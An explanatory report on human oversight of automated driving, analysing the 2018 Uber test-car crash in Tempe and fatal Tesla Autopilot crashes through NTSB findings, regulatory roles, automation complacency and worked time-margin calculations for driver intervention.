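# Fatal driver-assistance crashes and the legal duty of human oversight of AI

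## Supervised automation, crash investigations and the time a human has to act

A legal duty of human oversight requires a person to watch an automated system while it works and step in when it fails. The EU AI Act, for example, imposes such a duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Whether that person can prevent harm depends partly on physics and partly on how months of uneventful watching affect their attention.

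Much of the hard evidence on how people supervise automation comes from cars. Since the mid-2010s carmakers have sold vehicles that steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises, and some drivers have not stepped in when they needed to. The first fatal US crash of this kind happened on May 7, 2016, in Williston, Florida, according to *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* by Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US crash investigator. More recently, Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported that the US vehicle regulator was investigating comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot, after five collisions with stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11.

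The term "supervising human" covers both a driver using driver assistance and an office reviewer who signs off a machine's decisions. The driver's case differs because the car often records when the hazard appeared, where the driver was looking and when the brakes came on.

### Partial automation and automated driving systems

Most people in the field sort driving automation by the six levels in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International is an engineering standards body, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator, has adopted its scale. The last column matters most for oversight.

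| Level | Name | What the system does | Who watches for hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed together | Driver, constantly |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives in limited conditions | System, but the driver must take over outside them |
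| 4 | High driving automation | Drives in limited areas or conditions with no driver needed | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives anywhere (not on sale) | System |

Partial automation typically combines two older features. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, and lane centering keeps the car between the lines. The driver is still driving, even though the car looks to a passenger as if it drives itself. SAE (2022) states in its chart of driving automation levels that "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with both feet off the pedals. Some versions also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they have the same duty to watch the road.

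Automatic emergency braking is a separate safety function that brakes when it detects an imminent collision. It is Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. A Level 2 car that has it may still hit something.

An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does the whole driving task, including responding to hazards, at least within a set area or set conditions. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had such a system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber was aiming for Level 4, but the system was still in development and depended on a human operator. The operator was a paid test employee whose job was to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to take control in an emergency.

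That difference affects what the employer and the carmaker can each fix. An employer can decide how many people sit in the car, how long their shifts run and whether anyone reviews the cabin video. A carmaker can't control these things for its customers and has to work mainly through the design of the car. A Level 2 driver and a test operator still have nearly the same task. Neither can count on a warning before a takeover, the moment when the human resumes control, and they often have to notice the need for one unprompted.

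### Who investigates and who regulates

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It publishes a probable cause, its formal finding of why a crash happened, along with safety recommendations that it has no power to enforce. After Tempe, the agency asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies that test automated driving systems on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. In April 2026, more than six years later, the NTSB still listed both requests as "Open – Unacceptable Response" in its overview *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*.

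The NTSB also does not assign blame. Its proceedings have no opposing parties and aim to prevent future accidents. Its findings of probable cause are claims about causation, but readers could mistake them for verdicts because those for these crashes tend to begin with a human failure. In Tempe, it was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. In two fatal Ford crashes in 2024, it was the driver's failure to respond to stopped vehicles.

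Congress also kept these findings out of civil trials. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, lawyers may not use any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages from that accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014) applies this bar only to the Board's own report, which states the probable cause, and leaves the investigators' factual reports admissible. Investigators may also testify, by deposition or in writing, about facts they gathered, but may not offer opinions. The stated aim is to keep the Board from being drawn into lawsuits or influencing them. A jury can therefore learn how fast a car was going and when its brakes came on, but not what the Board concluded from those facts. The statute covers civil suits for damages and does not mention criminal trials.

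Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA, which is part of the Department of Transportation, can set federal safety standards for vehicles, investigate suspected defects and require recalls. Its investigations usually take 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Under the recall provisions of the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, once the Secretary of Transportation decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, the Secretary has no discretion and "shall order the manufacturer" to notify owners and remedy the defect. Manufacturers also recall vehicles voluntarily, and an over-the-air update can be the remedy for software. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which Level 2 or more advanced automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

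The NTSB and NHTSA can run separate investigations of the same crash, as in the case Campbell (2026) described in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The NTSB can explain such a crash, but only NHTSA can order a change to the car.

Neither agency licenses drivers. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the states handle licensing and traffic law, while NHTSA handles vehicle standards. Different governments therefore regulate the car and the person supervising it. In 2026 Homendy complained that the US sets no minimum performance standards for driver-assistance technologies and leaves carmakers to test against their own.

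### Complacency, bias and driver monitoring

Automation complacency is the decline in people's monitoring of a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB concluded from the research that the better the automation, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure. Drivers stay alert when a system fails every ten minutes, but not when it fails once a year. Better automation can still make a car safer overall, because the risk depends on how often the system fails multiplied by how often the human misses the failure, and failures can become rarer faster than people become worse at catching them. Knowing about complacency doesn't prevent it. Homendy drives a Level 2 Subaru and often uses its adaptive cruise control, but she avoids lane centering because, she says, "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted."

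Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A biased supervisor checks, sees the conflict and still sides with the machine, whereas a complacent one has stopped checking. Either can lead to the same crash, for example when a driver hits a stopped truck because he was looking at a phone, or because he saw the truck and trusted the car to brake. Bias is probably the bigger concern in office work, since the reviewer usually has the file open and some time to read it.

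Carmakers try to counter inattention with driver monitoring systems, which estimate whether the driver is attentive and give a warning if not. Some sense the small forces that hands apply to the steering wheel. Others use a camera to follow the driver's eyes and head. Both measure attention only indirectly, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, or face the road while thinking about something else. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the settings for the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, a first warning appears after 15 seconds without steering input. In both that mode and the hands-free mode, the camera system treats a driver as distracted if they look away from the road continuously for more than 5 seconds.

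### The time margin

Suppose an attentive driver is approaching a stationary object in the lane ahead. The time margin is how long the driver has to notice the object and decide what to do before even full braking would be too late to avoid a collision. It depends only on the distance *d* at which the object becomes visible, the car's speed *v*, and the deceleration *a* under full braking.

Without braking, the car reaches the hazard *d*/*v* seconds after it comes into view. Stopping from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which the car would cover in *v*/(2*a*) seconds at its original speed. Braking has to begin at least that long before the car would have arrived, so the margin is:

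$$T = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 30 m/s (about 67 mph) and braking at 8 m/s² needs 56 metres to stop. That is hard braking but realistic on a dry road, since police in Tempe found that the Uber vehicle could average 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². Without braking, the car would cover those 56 metres in 1.9 seconds. If the driver can see the hazard from 150 metres, which is 5.0 seconds away, the margin before braking must start is about 3.1 seconds. If the hazard becomes visible only at 60 metres, or 2.0 seconds away, perhaps because it is unlit or a vehicle in front has just swerved out of the way, the margin is about 0.1 second.

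Nobody can notice a hazard, decide what to do and move a foot in a tenth of a second. At 60 metres, then, even a conscientious driver with a legal duty to supervise cannot prevent this collision by braking. With three seconds, a driver who is already looking at the road has a real chance, though how good that chance is depends on measured reaction times.

Speed counts twice in the formula because a faster car arrives sooner and also needs longer to stop. At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the same two sight distances give 6.3 and 1.8 seconds. Cutting the speed by a third doubles the longer margin and raises the shorter one from too little time to act to barely enough.

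The stationary case matters because the car may not brake unless the driver does. Ford told the NTSB that above 65 mph, just under 30 m/s, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for signs and overpasses mistaken for stopped cars. Ford also did not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark.

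The 5-second limit on looking away seems long compared with these numbers. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 150 metres in that time, so a driver who looked down just as a stopped vehicle came into view 150 metres ahead could reach it at about the moment the first warning was due.

Supervising the automation can also delay a driver's braking. Someone driving manually brakes on seeing the hazard, but a supervising driver may first wait to see whether the car will handle it. Suppose the automation normally slows at a firm 4 m/s². From 30 m/s it would start braking about 112 metres from the hazard, so until then the driver cannot tell from the lack of braking whether it has failed. After that point, the driver has 1.9 seconds to begin full braking in time to stop. A driver who saw the hazard at 150 metres and waited until 112 metres to see whether the system would brake has used up 1.2 of the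 original 3.1 seconds.

The formula leaves several things out. Brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force, which by itself could use up the 0.1-second margin. A driver who is too late to brake can sometimes avoid the crash by steering, if the next lane is clear and the car stays under control. Late braking also makes a crash less severe when it cannot prevent it. A driver who sees the hazard at 60 metres and takes a full second to brake will hit it at about 20 m/s instead of 30, with less than half the energy.

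A moving hazard can lengthen or shorten the margin. If the vehicle 60 metres ahead is travelling at a steady 20 m/s, the gap closes at only 10 m/s, and the margin grows from 0.1 to 5.4 seconds. A pedestrian who steps into the road can shorten it, because the driver's time starts only when it is apparent that the person will cross, and by then the car may already be too close to stop in time.

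## The Uber test car crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 driving itself on a test route in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted the car with its experimental automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the test operator, sat alone at the wheel.

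This was the NTSB's first investigation of a fatal crash involving a self-driving test vehicle, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). The evidence is unusually good because the car logged how its software classified Herzberg from moment to moment, and a camera in the cabin filmed where Vasquez was looking.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was walking from the central median toward the right-hand curb, so she had to cross the left lane before reaching the car's lane. There was no crosswalk. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the car was travelling at about the 45 mph limit. The table follows the NTSB's reconstruction.

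| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | None yet | None | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | Lidar (laser ranging) detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Label changes |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Car leaves a curve, 243 feet away |
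| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane | Label changes several times |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Label changes |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Label persists |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Software registers an emergency and suppresses braking |
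| 1 | about 43 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Vasquez steers left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly beforehand for a right turn at the next intersection, not in response to Herzberg.

Radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system tracked her until the collision, but it failed to predict correctly where she would go. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and predicted that they would stay where they were.

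Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions, losing the record of Herzberg's steady movement across the road. It alternately predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, neither of which would have put her in front of the car. If the software had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it could have used her measured speed and direction to predict that she would cross, but it never did. It also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

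At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software registered an object partly in the car's lane, judged it to be motionless, and planned to pass it on the right, the direction Herzberg was walking. The car could no longer carry out that plan 0.3 seconds later.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the system detected one, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the car braked if braking within those limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and started to slow gently, without braking hard even to soften the impact.

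These limits determined which emergencies the design left to the operator. Within them, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, partly because the braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. It therefore had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would have reached a stationary obstacle, and anything detected later counted as an emergency. An operator using the car's full braking had to start 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle. When the system detected such an emergency, the operator therefore had at most about a second to start braking, but the system stayed silent for a second, so it was too late to stop by the time an alert sounded.

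Uber treated the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. At the car's speed, this could work only if the operator had already seen the hazard.

### What an attentive operator could have done

When radar first detected Herzberg, the car was at the end of a curve, coming out from under an overpass, and drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane. The NTSB therefore focused on the moment the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact and 243 feet (74 metres) from the collision point. Herzberg had just entered the left lane. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight.

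The time-margin formula gives a longer figure. With the recorded speed of 44.8 mph (20.0 m/s) and full braking at 9.0 m/s²:

$$T = \frac{74}{20.0} - \frac{20.0}{2 \times 9.0} \approx 3.7 - 1.1 = 2.6 \text{ seconds}$$

The Board apparently subtracted the car's full stopping time, which it gives as 2.1 seconds from a speed of 44 mph. Subtracting 2.1 from 3.9 leaves 1.8, close to the Board's figure, and subtracting it from 5.6 leaves exactly the 3.5 seconds the Board allowed from the first radar detection. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed, so the Board should have subtracted only about half of the 2.1 seconds. Its estimate was about 0.7 seconds too strict, which if anything favored Vasquez.

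The driver also did not need to stop completely. Herzberg was moving, so slowing the car enough would have given her time to walk clear.

When the software registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was 1.2 seconds from impact. Full braking had to begin about 1.1 seconds before impact, which left about 0.1 second to react. Even an immediate alert would have come too late for anyone to stop the car. Vasquez could have prevented the collision only by seeing Herzberg without an alert.

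It is unclear whether an attentive person would have seen Herzberg in time. On the car's forward video, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, shoes first. If Vasquez's view had been that poor, her margin would have been about 0.9 seconds, and most people would probably have hit Herzberg. However, investigators who visited the site at the same hour a few days later found visibility considerably better than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet. The officer knew what to look for and had plenty of time to look, so the test is better evidence about the lighting than about how soon an unprepared driver would have reacted.

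Marc Green, an expert witness who writes about human error, argues in *Death By Uber 4* that many or most ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg too, because her clothes and bicycle were dark and she approached from the side in a place where nobody expects a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded only that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. That seems reasonable, because an operator who began full braking 1.5 seconds after reaching the straight would have stopped with room to spare, and one who took 3 seconds would have hit Herzberg at about 27 mph instead of 39.

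An earlier alert gives some evidence of how quickly Vasquez responded to the system. About 19 minutes before the crash, it sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. That response would have been slightly too slow to stop for Herzberg if an alert had sounded at the start of the straight, but fast enough if it had sounded at the first radar detection, when the margin was about 4.2 seconds. The software did not issue an alert then because it did not yet predict a conflict.

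### What the operator was doing

Cabin video shows Vasquez looking down toward the bottom of the center console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34 percent of the time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. Her longest glance, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road on the previous lap. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, but she denied watching it. Prosecutors later charged her over the death.

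By then Vasquez had completed the 11.2-mile route 73 times in autonomous mode. She had spent 152 hours in that mode altogether, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Little in the fleet's record would have made constant watching seem urgent. Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

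The NTSB ruled out fatigue, drugs and ignorance of the system. It called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

### What Uber had arranged

On paper, Uber had given its operators much of what a supervising human needs. They trained for at least three weeks, including closed-course exercises with motorized dummies as pedestrians, and had to pass written and driving tests. An operator could disengage the system immediately by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the console. Uber banned the use of hand-held phones in the driver's seat, with dismissal as the penalty, and put up posters about the ban near the drivers' lounge in Tempe.

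Uber rarely checked whether operators followed these rules. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors told investigators that they seldom watched the video. The company said managers made spot-checks, usually after someone had reported an infraction, but it could not document how often. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

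Uber knew that its phone ban was not enough. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the ban, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Eighteen is a small number compared with the 254 operators in Tempe alone, but more probably broke the ban, since Uber rarely checked.

About five months before the crash, Uber also removed the second person from the car. Until then, one operator had watched the road while another, in the passenger seat, noted anything unusual on a laptop. A new tablet made note-taking simpler, and Uber decided that one person could do both jobs, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she no longer had a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or objected to her using a phone.

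The XC90 had another safeguard, Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched these systems off whenever its own was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritize competing commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations, because the slower car gave Herzberg time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph.

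Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed on the approach. Still, a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research body, supports the result. In that test, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it. The warning alone might have helped Vasquez, since at 2.5 seconds she still had a margin of about 1.4 seconds.

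Nobody at Uber's self-driving unit was responsible for weighing these decisions together. The unit had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Arizona did not make up for this, because it required a written statement that a car met certain basic requirements only from companies testing with nobody inside. Uber always had someone inside, so it did not have to submit anything. In effect, Arizona also relied on the operator, and it did not ask how Uber kept her attentive.

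### The probable cause and an objection to it

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired. Herzberg's blood had tested positive for methamphetamine.

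Green thinks this contradicts the Board's own analysis. The Board had concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and that Uber had done too little about it. If so, Green argues, Vasquez behaved predictably for someone in her position, and the cause lies mainly with those who put her there. He suspects the Board simply chose the human action closest in time to the crash, though Herzberg's walking into the car's path and the software's errors were just as close.

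A lapse can be predictable and still be what allowed a crash to happen, so there is no strict contradiction. But ranking the causes requires some principle, and the Board did not state one. This omission is awkward because the Board treated the software differently from the operator. It reasoned that a system in development is bound to fail, so the risk depends on the safeguards around it, and its statement of probable cause does not mention the software's errors. The same reasoning could apply to an operator whose attention is bound to lapse, yet the statement lists her lapse first.

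The objection is weaker when applied to what the Board found Vasquez had done. Wandering attention may be unavoidable, but starting a television show before the car reached the public road, against a rule she had been taught, looks more like a choice. The Board called the 26.5-second glance "deliberate" but never quite explained how it could also be a typical effect of complacency. Perhaps complacency made the choice feel safe. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, suggested this in a concurring statement when he asked why anyone would do such a thing and pointed to the 73 successful trips.

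Whether the job or Vasquez herself better explains her phone use depends on how many other operators regularly watched their phones. Uber caught 18 doing so, which suggests that she was not a lone exception. Uber could have used its camera footage to find out how common this was, but it did not review the video systematically.

Green goes too far in concluding that the operator's looking away did not affect the outcome. That is true only if visibility was about as poor as it appears in the video, and investigators at the site disputed that it was. His conclusion also weakens his case against Uber, because Uber's failure to keep its operators attentive matters much less if an attentive operator could not have saved Herzberg. Green could reply that complacency also slows people who are looking at the road. But then better countermeasures against complacency might have given an operator who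 was watching the road enough time to react, so it would matter whether she was looking.

He also worries that most readers will conclude from the finding that Vasquez was to blame. Some specialists did not read it that way. The European Transport Safety Council put Uber's failings in its headline, *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019). NACTO, an association of US city transport officials, praised the Board's focus on systemic causes in *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards in Place for Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Across U.S*. Robert Sumwalt, the Board's chairman, had opened its meeting by calling the actions of both the operator and the automated system "symptoms of a deeper problem", as IndustryWeek reported. Although the Board named a person first in the probable cause, it addressed all six of its recommendations to institutions, including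 regulators and Uber.

### What Uber changed afterward

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation that spring. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The lower speed alone made supervision much easier, because from the same 74 metres an operator has a margin of about 6.0 seconds at 25 mph instead of 2.6.

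The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. When Uber ran the Tempe data through the new version, it found that the software would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The developers already knew about this hazard, so the result is weaker evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

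Uber also left Volvo's warning and emergency braking switched on. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. These changes took at most nine months, which suggests the technical conflict had been a poor reason to go without the safeguard.

Uber put a second operator back in the car, so the one in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over when needed. It limited time in that seat to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

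A monitor with the 5-second limit that Ford later used might not have helped with Vasquez's last glance, because she looked down for about 5 seconds and the chime would have sounded at about the moment she looked up. But it would have sounded during her 26.5-second glance more than 20 minutes earlier, and a supervisor reviewing reports from previous shifts might have discovered any such habit long before the crash. Such monitoring probably does more good by changing operators' behavior over weeks than by alerting them in the last few seconds before a crash.

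Uber set up a separate safety department and began building a formal safety management system, which it expected to take four or five years. The NTSB said these changes and the new oversight of operators began to address the deficiencies. In August 2020 the company also promised to publish more safety information about its self-driving cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). Arizona had been slower to react. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, another developer could still legally test there as Uber had, with one operator and without applying to the state.

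## Fatal Tesla Autopilot crashes and the 2023 recall

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-centering feature called Autosteer. Tesla could not supervise its customers the way Uber could supervise its test operators, so it had to rely on warnings, the owner's manual and the design of the car. Between 2016 and 2019, three drivers using Autopilot died in crashes that the NTSB investigated.

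| | Williston, Florida (2016) | Mountain View, California (2018) | Delray Beach, Florida (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's failure | Did not detect a truck turning across the road | Steered out of its lane toward a concrete barrier | Did not brake for a truck crossing the road |
| Speed at impact | 74 mph | 71 mph | 69 mph |
| How long the problem was visible | Up to 10.4 seconds | 5.9 seconds from the start of the steering error | Roughly 3 seconds (estimated below) |
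| Driver's last recorded input | Raised the cruise speed 111 seconds before impact | No force on the wheel in the last 6 seconds | Switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds before impact |
| Hands-off warnings | 7 visual, 6 of them followed by a chime | Several visual and 1 audible, earlier in the drive | Too soon after switching on for one |

### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a truck turned left across a divided highway in front of a Tesla Model S. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

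Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect crossing traffic, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The cruise control therefore held the car's speed, the collision warning did not sound and the automatic emergency braking did not activate. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about their models up to 2016, and none said it had designed its emergency braking for vehicles crossing the car's path.

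The driver could have seen the truck from 1,132 feet (345 metres) away, or 10.4 seconds at his speed. He probably had less warning than that, because a witness saw the car come over a crest before the truck started to turn, and a truck waiting in a turn lane is not yet a hazard. But a truck of that length takes several seconds to cross. At 74 mph, full braking at 8 m/s² had to begin 2.1 seconds before impact. If the danger became apparent only 5 seconds before impact, an attentive driver would still have had about 2.9 seconds to react. The Board concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

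The Tesla driver did not brake or steer. In 37 minutes with Autopilot on, the car had detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for 25 seconds in all. It had also displayed seven "Hold Steering Wheel" messages, which suggests that he touched the wheel mainly in response to them. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop and could not establish why he was inattentive.

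The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

### Mountain View, 2018

On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang, 38, was driving a Model X south on US Highway 101, with Autopilot following another vehicle at about 65 mph. Ahead, an exit lane split off to the left. Between the exit and the main lanes was a widening paved wedge that ended at a concrete barrier.

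According to data Tesla gave investigators, Autosteer began steering left into the wedge 5.9 seconds and about 560 feet before the crash (CollisionWeek, 2020). The car then sped up toward its set speed of 75 mph. It detected no force from Huang's hands on the wheel from the start of the steering error until impact.

Huang also got no collision warning. According to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, Tesla's collision avoidance systems were not designed to detect a crash attenuator, the crushable cushion in front of a barrier. An earlier collision had crushed this one, and California had not repaired it. The NTSB thought Huang would probably have survived if the state had repaired it.

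In a statement quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020), Tesla emphasized that Huang had "about five seconds and 150 meters of unobstructed view" of the divider and took no action. An attentive driver could almost certainly have avoided this crash. At about 67 mph, a driver could have waited 3.1 seconds before braking fully and still stopped within that distance, and steering back into the lane would probably have taken less room.

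The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* lists Huang's failure to respond as part of the probable cause and attributes it to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It also finds that the car's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" contributed to the crash by making it easier for him to become complacent.

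Tesla's point about the clear view does not rebut this second finding. The company also noted that the car had not detected Huang's hands for six seconds. Although the manual told drivers to hold the wheel at all times, Autopilot let them go without touching it for much longer than that. An older Tesla running that winter's software gave its first warning only after two or three minutes at highway speed.

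Huang's family said he had complained before the crash that Autopilot steered toward this same barrier. ABC7 News reported that investigation documents confirmed some of the family's account, including that he had taken over on earlier trips to stay in his lane.

This gave Huang a specific reason to watch the road there, which supports Tesla's side. It also means that his safety depended on catching a recurring fault every time. A driver who catches such an error 99 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of missing it at least once in 100 occurrences. The more reliable fix for a repeated error at a known place is to correct the software, or at least turn the system off there.

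The Board listed Autopilot's steering ahead of Huang's lack of response in this probable cause. Its probable cause for the Tempe crash had not included the software's errors. The Board did not explain the difference, but the reason may be that Autopilot created the hazard in Mountain View by leaving a safe lane, whereas the Uber car failed to respond to someone else's movement.

### Delray Beach, 2019

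The crash on March 1, 2019, closely resembled the one in Williston. At 6:17 a.m., a truck leaving a farm's driveway failed to stop at a stop sign and started across a highway. Neither the 50-year-old driver of an approaching Model 3 nor Autopilot braked, and the car drove under the trailer. The impact again sheared off the roof and killed the driver.

He had switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds before the impact, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for just under 8 seconds before it, according to Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*. A long, uneventful drive under automation therefore could not have dulled his attention. He may have come to trust the system on previous trips, or he may have switched it on to do something else.

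An attentive driver had less time here than in the other two crashes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives the truck's speed as about 11 mph, or 16 feet per second, and places the impact just behind the middle of the trailer. If the truck was about as long as the one in Williston, its front entered the car's path roughly 3 seconds before impact. Full braking from 69 mph had to begin 1.9 seconds before impact, leaving the driver about 1 second to react. A driver who noticed that the truck was not stopping at the sign would have had longer.

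So it is less certain that good supervision would have prevented this death, although late braking would have reduced the speed of the impact. The Board again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. It also found that Tesla contributed to the crash by not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and that NHTSA contributed by not developing a way to check that carmakers set such limits.

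### Why steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention

Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. The weight of a driver's hands was enough to register. In 2017 the NTSB called this a poor substitute for measuring attention, because driving is mainly a visual task and people can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

Detecting hands on the wheel is an unreliable way to measure a driver's attention. Fortune (2022) reported that in many of the crashes NHTSA later reviewed, drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but still took no action. A driver can also hold the wheel too lightly for the car to detect. In January 2018, a man's Model S hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, without injuring anyone. He said he had kept a light touch on the wheel, but the car detected his hands for only 78 seconds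 in 29 minutes of Autopilot use. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* listed among the causes Autopilot's design, which "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task".

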